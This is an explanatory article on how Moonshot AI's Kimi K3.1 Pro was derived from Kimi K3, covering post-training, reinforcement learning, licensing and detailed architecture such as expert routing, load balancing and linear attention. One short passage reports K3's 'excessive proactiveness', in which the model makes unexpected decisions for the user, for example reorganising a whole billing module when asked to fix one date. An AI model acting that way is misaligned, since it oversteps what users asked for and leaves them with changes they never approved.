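# How Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3

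## What Kimi K3.1 Pro is and what it takes over from Kimi K3

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a large language model, a program that reads text and images and writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched it on 23 October 2026 as the successor to Kimi K3, released that July. Both models have a published size of 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are used to process any one token, and both can take in about a million tokens at once. They differ mostly in their training. The launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, calls the new model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with substantially larger post-training compute".

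Moonshot sells access to its Kimi models through its own apps and through an API, a paid connection that lets other companies' software send text to the model and get an answer back. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot's sales, projected over a year at their current rate, passed $1 billion by August 2026, up from $300 million in June. Computing power is harder for the company to get, because US export controls keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese developers. Fortune (2026) quoted Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." Getting more out of an existing network instead of training a new, larger one would fit that constraint, although this is an inference about Moonshot's motives. The company still plans to make its next flagship bigger, according to Huxiu.

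Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only on its own services. On 27 July it made the trained parameters publicly available for download, along with a detailed technical report on K3. K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October, 99 days after K3, though Chinese outlets give the date as 24 October because it was already past midnight in Beijing. Moonshot had promised to release the new model's parameters by 4 November. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reported their release at eight in the morning on 5 November, Beijing time, when it was still 4 November in America.

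Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro with much less documentation than K3 has. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the announcement is a launch post and not a technical report. On launch day, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cited a score of 55 from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and Huxiu puts K3 at about 44 on the same index. Outsiders could therefore measure the improvement early on, so Maier slightly overstates the problem in saying that nobody outside Moonshot could check its numbers until the download arrived. The company's own short account is still the main source on how it improved the model.

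### The basic terms, through one bug fix

Suppose a shop's billing program prints the wrong due date on every invoice issued on 31 January, and a programmer asks Kimi to fix it. The model looks through the list of files, opens the one that calculates dates, and finds a line that adds one to the month without checking how many days the next month has. It edits the line and runs the program's tests. Two fail because the new code handles leap years incorrectly. The model reads the error messages and edits the code again, and every test passes.

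A model that works like this, using tools over many steps and choosing each step based on the last result, is called an agent. It does all of this by producing one token at a time, based on the text so far. A token is often a short word or part of one. The model's parameters are the numbers in its network that determine which token it produces, and training adjusts them. K3 and K3.1 Pro use only a small share of their parameters on each token, because the network sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts.

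The model only produces tokens, so it needs a harness to open a file. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. When the model writes a request to open the date file, the harness opens it and adds the contents to the model's next input. The complaint, the file, the failed tests and the model's own reasoning all accumulate in that input, which has to fit inside the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 English words. A single date bug would use very little of that, though a week's work on a large program might use a substantial part.

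Moonshot AI warns in its July launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3's output can become highly unstable if the harness doesn't pass all of the model's earlier reasoning back to it, or if a user switches to K3 partway through a session that another model began. In the billing example, a harness might drop the model's notes on why it changed the month calculation, and the second edit could then go wrong for reasons that have little to do with the model's skill.

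Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the first and by far the broader one, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of data. By the end, it has trained on a great deal of code, including many date functions and discussions of leap-year bugs, and can plausibly continue a half-written function. But it has had little practice at looking for the cause of a reported problem and noticing that its first fix was wrong.

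Post-training covers everything after that, and much of it is practice. In one part, the model learns by imitating examples of good answers. In another, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a higher reward. Moonshot enlarged the RL part for K3.1 Pro. RL requires environments, each of which combines a task with its tools, its starting files and a check that scores the result. The billing program with its bug still in place would make one, with the tests as the check. The model works inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where a bad command can do no harm.

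A rollout is one complete attempt, from reading the complaint to the last edit. Suppose the model makes eight rollouts on the billing bug and three end with every test passing. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. A common method compares each rollout's reward with that average, so a pass is 0.625 above it and a failure is 0.375 below. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the token choices in the three successful rollouts more likely and those in the other five less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight had passed, or all eight had failed, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. Repeated over very many tasks, this training can teach a habit such as running the tests before declaring a job finished, even though nobody wrote it down as a rule. The numbers here are illustrative, and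 Moonshot's own recipe for K3 is more elaborate.

Moonshot lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations and attributes it to training that emphasises long, difficult tasks. When the user's intention is unclear, K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. For example, a model with this tendency might reorganise the whole billing module when asked to correct one due date.

A benchmark has tasks, tools and a check, much like a set of training environments, but its score is used only to measure the model, not to change it. That is why a benchmark loses its value once its tasks are in the training data. Some of the benchmarks in the K3.1 Pro launch post are public, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives agents realistic jobs on a command line. Others, such as Kimi Code Bench, are Moonshot's own. Each score is for a model running in a particular harness. Moonshot used three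 harnesses for K3's agent tests (its own Kimi Code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex), and on some benchmarks different models ran in different harnesses.

### Weights, the Highspeed version and the licence

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. "Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source" because people who download the weights can run the model or train it further, but do not necessarily get the data or the means to reproduce them. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* notes that Moonshot has not disclosed the number or type of chips it used for K3's main pre-training, the number of training tokens, or the hours of chip time.

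Being able to download a model of this size does not mean being able to run it. At two bytes per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters fill 5.6 terabytes. Compressed to half a byte each, they still fill 1.4 terabytes, which, as 问舟 observes, puts the model practically out of reach of a single machine with consumer graphics cards. K3's download was 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running that model on linked systems of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. The realistic users of the weights are cloud providers, large companies and well-equipped laboratories. They need not rely on American chips for K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei has announced support for running the model on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems.

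Everyone else uses the model through Moonshot or another provider. On launch day Moonshot also offered Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed, which runs two to three times as fast as the standard version and is meant for work where a person waits for each reply. Willison notes that it costs twice as much, except for input still stored from an earlier request, which costs the same on both. Moonshot does not claim that Highspeed is more capable.

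Moonshot's licence terms for selling such access have become stricter over time. The licence for Kimi K2, from July 2025, required only credit. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes its condition that a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. According to Interconnected, a newsletter, any business that wants to resell K3 as a cloud service and has revenue above $20 million a year must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. The newsletter calls that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already over it. It is a twelfth of the K2 revenue threshold, which came to $240 million a year. The K3 condition does not apply to a company that runs the model for its own staff, since that is not reselling.

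K3.1 Pro's licence has its own name, "kimi-k3.1-pro", according to *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, Moonshot AI's page for the model on the download site Hugging Face. K3's revenue condition shows how Moonshot has recently treated companies that sell access to its models, but K3.1 Pro's terms may differ, so a cloud provider would have to follow the newer licence.

### What stayed the same, what changed and what is still open

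Kimi K3.1 Pro is nearly the same network as Kimi K3 with different weights, as the description "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" suggests. The exception is in attention, which lets a network use earlier tokens while processing the current one. K3 has 93 layers, according to *Kimi K3*, a walkthrough from SGLang, which makes software for running models. Of these, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a memory of fixed size however long the text is, and 24 use Gated MLA, a form of full attention that keeps a compressed record of every earlier token. 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro replaces some of the full-attention layers with gated sparse attention, which uses only a selection of the earlier tokens, so that long texts take fewer computing resources to process. vLLM, which also makes software for running models, supports this account by describing K3.1 Pro as "sparse attention on a KDA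 hybrid".

The change is meant to save computation, so there is no particular reason to credit it with the model's higher scores. But it does mean that K3 and K3.1 Pro differ in more than the amount of training, so comparing them isolates the effect of that training slightly less well than Moonshot's phrase implies.

| | Feature | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
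| Same | Active parameters per token | 104 billion | About 104 billion |
| Same | Context window | 1 million tokens | About 1 million tokens |
| Same | Pre-training | Moonshot's original run | No new run, according to Huxiu |
| Changed | Post-training compute | The starting level | "Substantially larger" |
| Changed | Full-attention layers | 24 layers of Gated MLA | Sparse attention in place of some, according to 问舟 |
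| Left open | Chips, tokens and chip hours in pre-training | Undisclosed, according to Wallstreetcn | The same pre-training, so the same gap |
| Left open | Size of the increase in post-training | Does not apply | "Substantially larger" comes without a figure |
| Left open | Where the further training began | Does not apply | Moonshot's description fits two answers |

The last row needs some explanation. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model's parameters, known as checkpoints. The two natural starting points for K3.1 Pro are the checkpoint from the end of K3's pre-training, before it had practised any tasks, and the finished K3 released to the public in July. If Moonshot began from the finished model, K3.1 Pro is K3 with more practice, and it probably inherited K3's habits, including the overeager ones, along with its skills. If Moonshot went back to the pre-trained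 checkpoint, it ran all of post-training again on a larger budget, and the two models share only their pre-training.

"A post-trained version of Kimi K3" fits either history, and the Chinese coverage does not settle which is correct. Huxiu writes of further post-training on the existing foundation, and 问舟 writes that K3 served as the base, which can mean either a pre-trained checkpoint or whichever model the work started from. Moonshot very likely needed some training just to accommodate the new attention layers, whichever checkpoint it chose, because a layer that attends to only some of the earlier tokens has to learn which ones to pick, and the layers around it have to adjust. Huxiu's statement that the company did not redo pre-training does not rule out a shorter stage of this kind.

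## The mixture-of-experts network with 2.8 trillion parameters

Whichever checkpoint Moonshot started from, the extra training for K3.1 Pro adjusted a network designed for K3. The only known structural change is in attention. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the AI researcher Raschka finds the new sparse attention in all 24 layers where K3 had Gated MLA. Most of the parameters are in the experts. Moonshot probably kept the design of the experts the same, since the two models have the same parameter counts, but it has documented that design in detail only for K3.

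### One token's path through a layer

Each token is represented by a vector of 7,168 numbers. When Kimi reads the date file in the billing example, the vector for the word "month" passes through 93 layers, each of which changes it a little. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, such as the "+ 1" that follows "month" on the faulty line. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The first layer has one ordinary feed-forward network. The other 92 are mixture-of-experts layers, each with its own 896 routed experts, plus two shared experts that run on every token.

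An expert is a small feed-forward network. Nobody assigns it a subject, and any specialism emerges during training. The layer chooses among the 896 experts using a router, a single matrix that turns the token's 7,168 numbers into one score per expert. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model faster, sets out the calculation. A sigmoid function squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. To balance the load across experts, the layer adds a correction called a bias to each score, then selects the 16 experts with the highest totals. The bias affects only this selection. To get the experts' weights, the layer takes the 16 scores without the bias and divides each by their sum, so an expert that scored 0.8 counts for twice as much as one that scored 0.4. It then multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results to the outputs of the two shared experts.

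The model has shared experts because some processing is useful for nearly every token. With routed experts alone, many of the 896 would have to learn the same processing, because a token sent to one expert cannot use what another has learned. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a walkthrough of the technical report, the shared experts tend to learn this common processing because every token trains them, although nothing in the code forces them to.

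The published dimensions give each routed expert three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the routed experts hold 2.72 trillion of the model's 2.78 trillion parameters, or 98%. Each token uses 16 experts per layer, or 1.8% of them. The active share of the whole model is higher, at 104.2 billion parameters, or about 3.7%, because the other parts of the network run for every token. The chosen experts make up about 49 billion of the active parameters, which is less than half. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) gives 72 gigabytes for the attention weights, which would be roughly another 36 billion parameters if each takes two bytes.

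This sparsity reduces arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, a model does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token, so K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, where a dense network of the same size would need 5.6 trillion. Sparsity doesn't reduce the memory needed to hold the weights, because the next token may use any of the experts, so all of them have to stay loaded. On a busy server, it also does little to reduce the amount of weight data read from memory. If 256 tokens from different users pass through a layer together and spread evenly over the experts, the chance that none of them uses a given expert is (1 − 16/896)^256, or about 1%. The server therefore has to read nearly all the experts' weights, although each read serves the whole batch of 256 tokens.

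### Smaller vectors and bounded outputs

A model of this size runs on many chips, each holding some of the experts. Each token's vector travels to every chip that holds one of its 16 experts, and the results travel back. K3 reduces this traffic with a design called Stable LatentMoE. A matrix first shrinks the vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, and the routed experts work entirely at the smaller width. After the layer adds up their weighted outputs, another matrix expands the sum back to 7,168. At two bytes per number, each message between chips shrinks from about 14 kilobytes to 7.

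The original design comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. In *LatentMoE* (2026), the router and the shared experts keep the full width because they add little to the traffic. K3 does the same, judging by the dimensions in *GC-MoE K3*, although *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* says the shrinking happens before the router runs.

Moonshot uses the saving to run more experts on each token. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes increasing both the number of experts and the number chosen per token by the same factor as the vectors shrink. Kimi K2, Moonshot's previous generation, sent a full-width vector of 7,168 numbers to each of 8 experts. K3 sends a half-width vector of 3,584 numbers to each of 16, so twice as many experts work on each token with the same traffic in each layer. Raschka points out in *latent moe* that Moonshot compresses the vector less than NVIDIA, whose Nemotron models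 shrink it to a quarter of its width. The two extra matrices add some arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Think Smart About Sparse Compute* puts this at about 9% of Kimi K2's computation in NVIDIA's own version of the design, which is only a rough guide to the added computation in K3.

The extra matrices also make training less stable. The routed path now has about four matrix multiplications in a row, and without some limit the numbers can grow out of control. "Stable" in the name refers to Moonshot's remedies. One is a normalisation step that rescales the numbers to a standard average size just before the vector expands again. Another is SiTU-GLU, the activation function inside each expert.

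An activation function is a simple curve that the network applies between matrix multiplications, without which several matrices in a row could do no more than one. Two of the expert's three matrices each produce 3,072 numbers from the input, and the activation function combines these in pairs. Call one number in a pair g, the gate, and the other u. The common choice, SwiGLU, multiplies g × σ(g) × u, where σ is the sigmoid function. SiTU-GLU is

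SiTU-GLU(g, u) = [4 × tanh(g/4) × σ(g)] × [25 × tanh(u/25)]

The function tanh stays close to its input for small values and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones. The first bracket therefore stays within 4 of zero and the second within 25, so their product cannot exceed 100 in size. The two functions hardly differ for ordinary inputs. With g = 1 and u = 2, SwiGLU gives 1.46 and SiTU-GLU gives 1.43. For large inputs, such as g = 20 and u = 100, SwiGLU gives 2,000 and SiTU-GLU gives 99.9. Outliers like 2,000 are especially harmful in low-precision arithmetic, because representing one huge value means rounding all the normal ones more coarsely.

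### Keeping all 896 experts in use

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to score well early in training receives more tokens, so it learns faster and scores even better. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes how the neglected experts get too little training signal to improve, while the popular ones become bottlenecks. With 896 experts, a large part of those 2.72 trillion parameters could end up contributing little to the model's output.

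An early remedy added a penalty for uneven loads to the quantity that training minimises. This penalty can conflict with the model's main task by pushing tokens away from the experts that suit them best. A later method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used in its V3 model, adjusts each expert's bias instead. After each training step, it lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a fixed amount and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. Its drawback is that the adjustment is the same size whether an expert has one token too many or a million.

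Quantile Balancing calculates how large the adjustment should be. Jianlin Su, a member of Moonshot's Kimi Team, described it in a blog post in February 2026, according to Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*. Suppose a batch has m tokens, each of which goes to k of n experts. The target load is then q = mk/n tokens per expert. The method works as follows:

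1. For each token, add the current biases to the scores and rank the experts. The top k process the token. The total of the expert in place k + 1 is the token's cutoff, which an expert has to beat to be selected.
2. For each expert and each token, subtract the token's cutoff from the expert's original score. The result is the expert's margin on that token.
3. Sort each expert's margins from largest to smallest and take the one in place q + 1. The new bias is the negative of that number. If the cutoffs stay where they are and no margins tie, exactly q tokens now clear the bar for that expert.
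4. Subtract the average of the new biases from each of them, which leaves every ranking unchanged, and use the results for the next batch.

In an example with six tokens and three experts, A, B and C, each token goes to one expert, so the target is 6 × 1/3 = 2 tokens per expert. All biases start at zero, so the cutoff is the second-highest score.

| Token | Scores for A, B, C | Expert before | Cutoff | Margins for A, B, C | Expert after |
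|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | A | 0.4 | 0.5, 0, −0.3 | A |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | A | 0.4 | 0.4, 0, −0.2 | A |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | A | 0.5 | 0.1, 0, −0.4 | B |
| 4 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.1 | B | 0.4 | 0, 0.3, −0.3 | B |
| 5 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 0.2, −0.3, 0 | C |
| 6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 0.1, −0.4, 0 | C |

At first A has five tokens, B has one and C has none. Since the target is two, the method sets each expert's bias to the negative of its third-largest margin. Those margins are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C, so the biases become −0.2, 0 and +0.2, which already average zero. On token 5, A's total falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and C's rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so the token moves to C. Token 3 moves to B, even though B's bias has not changed, because A's total on it has dropped to 0.4. After this single update, each expert has two tokens.

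The older method's result depends on the size of its fixed step. With a step of 0.003 on the same six tokens, it needs 34 updates to give each expert two tokens. With a step of 0.3, the first update overshoots and leaves A with no tokens, B with four and C with two. The second gives them three, one and two, and the loads then alternate between these two states forever. Somebody has to find a step size between the extremes, and Moonshot AI says it uses Quantile Balancing partly because it removes this sensitive setting.

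In real training, a single update will not usually give perfect balance, because the new biases apply to the next batch, which contains different tokens, and the cutoffs move when all the biases change at once. Still, Neitemeier and colleagues show that there is always a set of biases with which the router gives every expert its exact share of the tokens and reaches the highest total score possible under that constraint. In the example, balance lowers the total score of the chosen experts from 4.3 to 3.9, and no other balanced assignment does better.

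K3's training batches contain millions of tokens spread over many chips, and sorting all the margins in one place would take too much communication. Instead, each chip counts how many of its margins fall into each of about 1,000 ranges per expert. The chips then add up their counts to find approximately where the right margin lies. Neitemeier and colleagues note that the width of these ranges limits the accuracy, and they offer an exact method. They compared it with a cruder method in which chips average their separate results. The exact method reduced the worst overload of any expert from 92% above target to 74% above. They did not test it against Moonshot's version, so the experiment does not show how much K3 loses by approximating. After training, the biases stay fixed and the router works like any other.

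### Equal work for every chip

An expert can have the right load over a whole training step and still be badly overloaded at times within it, because its busy and quiet periods average out. The 74% in that experiment covers whole steps. Within the small groups of tokens that the chips process at one time, the busiest expert received more than six times its share. That model had only 7.5 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, so K3's figures may differ. *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* argues that some unevenness is even desirable, since it lets a model concentrate its knowledge of a field in a few experts.

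Uneven routing slows the hardware, because the chips have to wait for the slowest one before starting the next layer. Moonshot addresses this with software called MoonEP, described in *MoonEP* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). If each chip starts with S tokens and each token goes to K experts, the average chip has S × K pieces of work. MoonEP gives every chip exactly that number, however uneven the router's choices are.

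MoonEP balances the work across chips by temporarily copying experts. If four chips have 160, 90, 80 and 70 pieces of work, an equal share would be 100. The planner first moves 30 pieces from the most overloaded chip, the first, to the one with the most room, the fourth. It then moves 20 from the first chip to the third and 10 to the second. For each move, it copies the weights of the relevant experts into spare slots on the receiving chip, so that both copies can process some of the tokens. When training later computes adjustments to the copied weights, MoonEP sends them back to the chip where the expert normally resides.

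Copying experts needs spare memory, but according to Moonshot AI, a balanced plan always exists with at most E/R extra experts per chip, where E is the number of experts in a layer and R is the number of chips sharing them. With 896 experts on 32 chips, each chip has 28 experts of its own and room for 28 more. Those copies would take up less than two gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, plus space for the adjustments, and all 92 layers can reuse the same slots. The balanced plan also fixes in advance exactly how much data each chip will receive, whereas DeepEP, DeepSeek's software for the same job, has to allow for every chip sending all its tokens to the same place.

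In Moonshot's own tests on eight NVIDIA H20 chips, as the routing became more uneven, the time per training step stayed flat with MoonEP but rose with DeepEP until the chips ran out of memory. Eight chips is a small system for a model like K3, and copying experts across a larger one could take longer. Quantile Balancing is still needed with MoonEP, because MoonEP can keep every chip busy while hundreds of experts receive no tokens, and those experts would not be trained.

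### Drawing on earlier blocks of layers

Attention Residuals change how a token's vector gets from one layer to the next. In an ordinary network, each attention or feed-forward part adds its output to a running total, and the next part takes that total as its input. When the token "month" reaches layer 60, the total is its original vector plus 118 later additions, all with a weight of one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Residuals* that the total keeps growing with depth, while each layer's contribution becomes a smaller part of it. If layer 5 added the information that "month" is a variable in a program, layer 60 has no direct way to give that contribution more weight.

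Attention Residuals replace the running total with a weighted sum. Each layer compares a learned vector with the earlier outputs and gives more weight to closer matches. The weights add up to one and depend on the token, so "month" in a program and "month" in a novel can draw on different earlier layers. In *attention residuals*, Raschka writes this as a change from h = Σ vᵢ to h = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where h is the input to a layer, the v's are the original vector and the earlier outputs, and the α's are the weights.

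Keeping every earlier output available would use too much memory, so K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks of up to 12. Within a block, K3 adds outputs as usual, and it applies the weighting to the block totals. For example, layer 60, at the end of the fifth block, weights only six items: the token's original vector, the totals of the four finished blocks, and the running total of its own block.

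Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a Moonshot model with 48 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it improved the results on every task they evaluated. In separate experiments with five model sizes, the block version did as well as an ordinary network trained with 1.25 times as much compute. According to Raschka's summary of K3's technical report, the overhead is about 4% in training and 2% in use. That is worthwhile if the benefit holds in a model nearly sixty times as large as the 48-billion-parameter one. At least one other developer has used the block version, in a model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

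### Kimi K2 and the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency

The table compares K3 with Kimi K2, from July 2025, because Moonshot uses K2 as the baseline for its efficiency claim. The K2 figures come from Moonshot and the commentaries *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, except for the layer count and activation function, which LMSYS lists for K2.5, a later member of the K2 family.

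| Feature | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Active share | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Routed experts per layer | 384 | 896 |
| Routed experts chosen per token | 8 | 16 |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | 2 |
| Vector width in routed experts | 7,168 | 3,584 |
| Activation function | SwiGLU | SiTU-GLU |
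| Link between layers | Running total | Attention Residuals |
| Attention heads | 64 | 96 |
| Context window | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |

Moonshot describes K3 as sparser than K2, which is true of the routed experts, where the share used per token fell from 2.1% to 1.8%. But the share of all parameters used per token rose, because K3 puts a larger share of its parameters into parts that run for every token. K3 does about 3.2 times as much arithmetic per token as K2, excluding the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

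This is consistent with the claim that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, because that claim is about training. Moonshot measured validation loss, which is how badly a model predicts text held back from its training data, and fitted a curve for each design showing how the loss falls as training compute rises. To reach the same loss, K2's design needs 2.5 times as much compute as K3's. K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so K3's methods should reach the same loss with about 1.2 × 10²⁴. This is not the amount of compute Moonshot used to train K3, which it has not disclosed.

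The figure therefore does not mean that K3 is 2.5 times as capable as K2, or that it is cheaper to run. It also does not help explain why K3.1 Pro is better than K3, since both models share the same pre-training.

In the abstract of the technical report, Moonshot AI attributes the 2.5-fold improvement to the new attention, Attention Residuals and Stable LatentMoE "together with" better data and training recipes. Data may matter a good deal here, because a model can predict held-back text better simply by training on material that resembles it more. The model card is less clear. It mentions the improvement at the end of a sentence about the new architecture and its 16 active experts out of 896, which can give the impression that the network design produced the whole gain.

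Moonshot's published summaries do not divide the factor of 2.5 among these causes, but at least two of them have comparable figures from smaller models. The figure for Attention Residuals is 1.25, and Moonshot's Kimi Linear paper, from October 2025, reports about 1.16 for mixing KDA with full attention instead of using full attention throughout. If both gains carried over to K3 and multiplied, they would account for a factor of about 1.45, leaving about 1.7 for everything else, including the mixture-of-experts design, the data and the training recipe.

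## How the model reads up to a million tokens

K3's context window of 1,048,576 tokens is about eight times as large as Kimi K2's. K3 limits the memory this requires by storing compressed records in its 24 Gated MLA layers and using a fixed-size memory in its 69 KDA layers. K3.1 Pro keeps the KDA layers and uses sparse attention in the other 24.

### Why ordinary attention becomes expensive

Suppose Kimi has read the billing program and is about to write the corrected date line. It needs the name of the function that returns the number of days in a month, which may be thousands of tokens back. Attention finds it with three vectors per token, called the query, the key and the value. The layer computes each one by multiplying the token's own vector by a learned matrix. The query describes what information would help at this point in the text, the key describes what information a token offers,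 and the value is that information. For each new token, ordinary attention then does the following:

1. It takes the dot product of the new query with the key of every token so far, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A close match gives a high score.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, using a function called softmax. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials.
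3. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

A K3 layer does this in 96 parallel heads, each with its own matrices.

Any later query may match any earlier key, so the server has to keep all the keys and values in memory, in a store called the KV cache. The cache grows with every token, and so does the number of comparisons each new token needs, from a thousand for the thousandth token to a million for the millionth. In each layer, a text of N tokens takes about N²/2 comparisons per head, or 550 billion for a full window.

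### Replacing the list with one matrix

Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw dot product as the weight. The output for token t is then

oₜ = Σ (qₜ · kᵢ) vᵢ

where the sum runs over all tokens i up to t. Each term equals (kᵢvᵢᵀ)ᵀqₜ. The product kᵢvᵢᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of the key times the b-th number of the value. Since qₜ is the same in every term, it can move outside the sum:

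oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ, with Sₜ = Σ kᵢvᵢᵀ

The matrix S doesn't depend on the query, so the layer can build it as the tokens arrive, adding one matrix per token and then discarding that token's key and value. With vectors of 128 numbers, S always has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, and each token takes the same amount of work wherever it comes in the text. Softmax would prevent this, because its exponential and its division make every weight depend on one particular query.

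The drawback is that S only accumulates. If a program sets a variable to 1 and later to 4, both values stay in the matrix, and a query for the variable returns their sum.

### Forget, erase, write, read

KDA makes room in the matrix before it adds anything. Moonshot AI defines the update for each head as

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here αₜ is a list of 128 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each row of the memory, and βₜ is a single number between 0 and 1. The network calculates both from the current token. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, and the layer scales kₜ and qₜ to length one. The calculation has four steps:

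1. **Forget.** Multiply each row of the memory by its own α.
2. **Erase.** Look up what the faded memory returns for the current key, and subtract β times that content.
3. **Write.** Add the new value under the same key, multiplied by β.
4. **Read.** Apply the query to the updated memory, oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ.

A two-by-two memory is enough to show this. Suppose the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the variables "due" and "rate". The memory holds (10, 0) for "due" and (0, 10) for "rate". Then the program sets "due" to (2, 6), with α = (0.9, 0.5) and β = 1.

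| Step | Calculation | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Forget | Multiply row 1 by 0.9 and row 2 by 0.5 | 9, 0 | 0, 5 |
| Erase | The key (1, 0) returns (9, 0), so subtract that from row 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 |
| Write | Add (2, 6) to row 1 | 2, 6 | 0, 5 |
| Read | The query (1, 0) returns (2, 6) | 2, 6 | 0, 5 |

Plain linear attention would have returned (12, 6), a mixture of the old and new values. With β = 0.5, KDA would have replaced only half of the old content and returned (5.5, 3).

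Erasing clears whatever the memory returns for the current key, such as the old value of a variable, while forgetting also fades content that the key does not match, for example after the topic changes. An earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, fades the whole matrix at a single rate. KDA has 128 rates, so one row can keep its content through a long document while another loses most of its content within a few tokens. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that KDA is less flexible in the erase and write steps, where a single β still controls the whole edit.

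Moonshot compared the two designs on three artificial tasks before it built K3. A small model had to reproduce a sequence in reverse, recall the value stored under one of many keys, or keep track of a stack in which the last item added is the first to come off. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, KDA did at least as well as Gated DeltaNet at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens. On the first two tasks, it also reached full accuracy in about a third as many training steps. A third design, Mamba2, fades its memory but has no erase step, and it scored zero on all three tasks by 1,024 tokens. These sequences are far shorter than K3's million-token window, so the tests are better evidence for the choice of update rule than for the use of KDA at that length.

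### Why K3 limits how fast the memory can fade

K3 calculates each α as eᵍ, where g always lies between −5 and 0, so at least 0.67% of a row's content survives each forget step. Kimi Linear, the 48-billion-parameter model in which Moonshot AI first tried KDA, had no such limit. Moonshot AI added the limit to K3 so that more of the calculation could run on the fastest part of the chip.

Applied one token at a time, the KDA formula takes a million small sequential steps to read a million-token prompt. This suits the hardware badly, because an NVIDIA H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on its Tensor Cores, which multiply matrices at 16-bit precision, but only about 67 trillion on its general-purpose units. Moonshot's software, FlashKDA, therefore processes tokens in blocks of 16. It uses matrix multiplications to calculate how the 16 tokens affect one another, and it updates the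 memory once per block, or 65,536 times for a full window. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as processing one token at a time.

Fading complicates those multiplications. Suppose α is 0.5 at every step and token 3 reads something that token 1 wrote. The content has faded twice, to 0.25 of its original strength. The software has to split this number into one factor for the reading token and one for the writing token so that it can handle all pairs of tokens in a single matrix multiplication. It gets 0.25 by dividing the total fading from the start of the block to token 3 (0.125) by the total fading up to token 1 (0.5).

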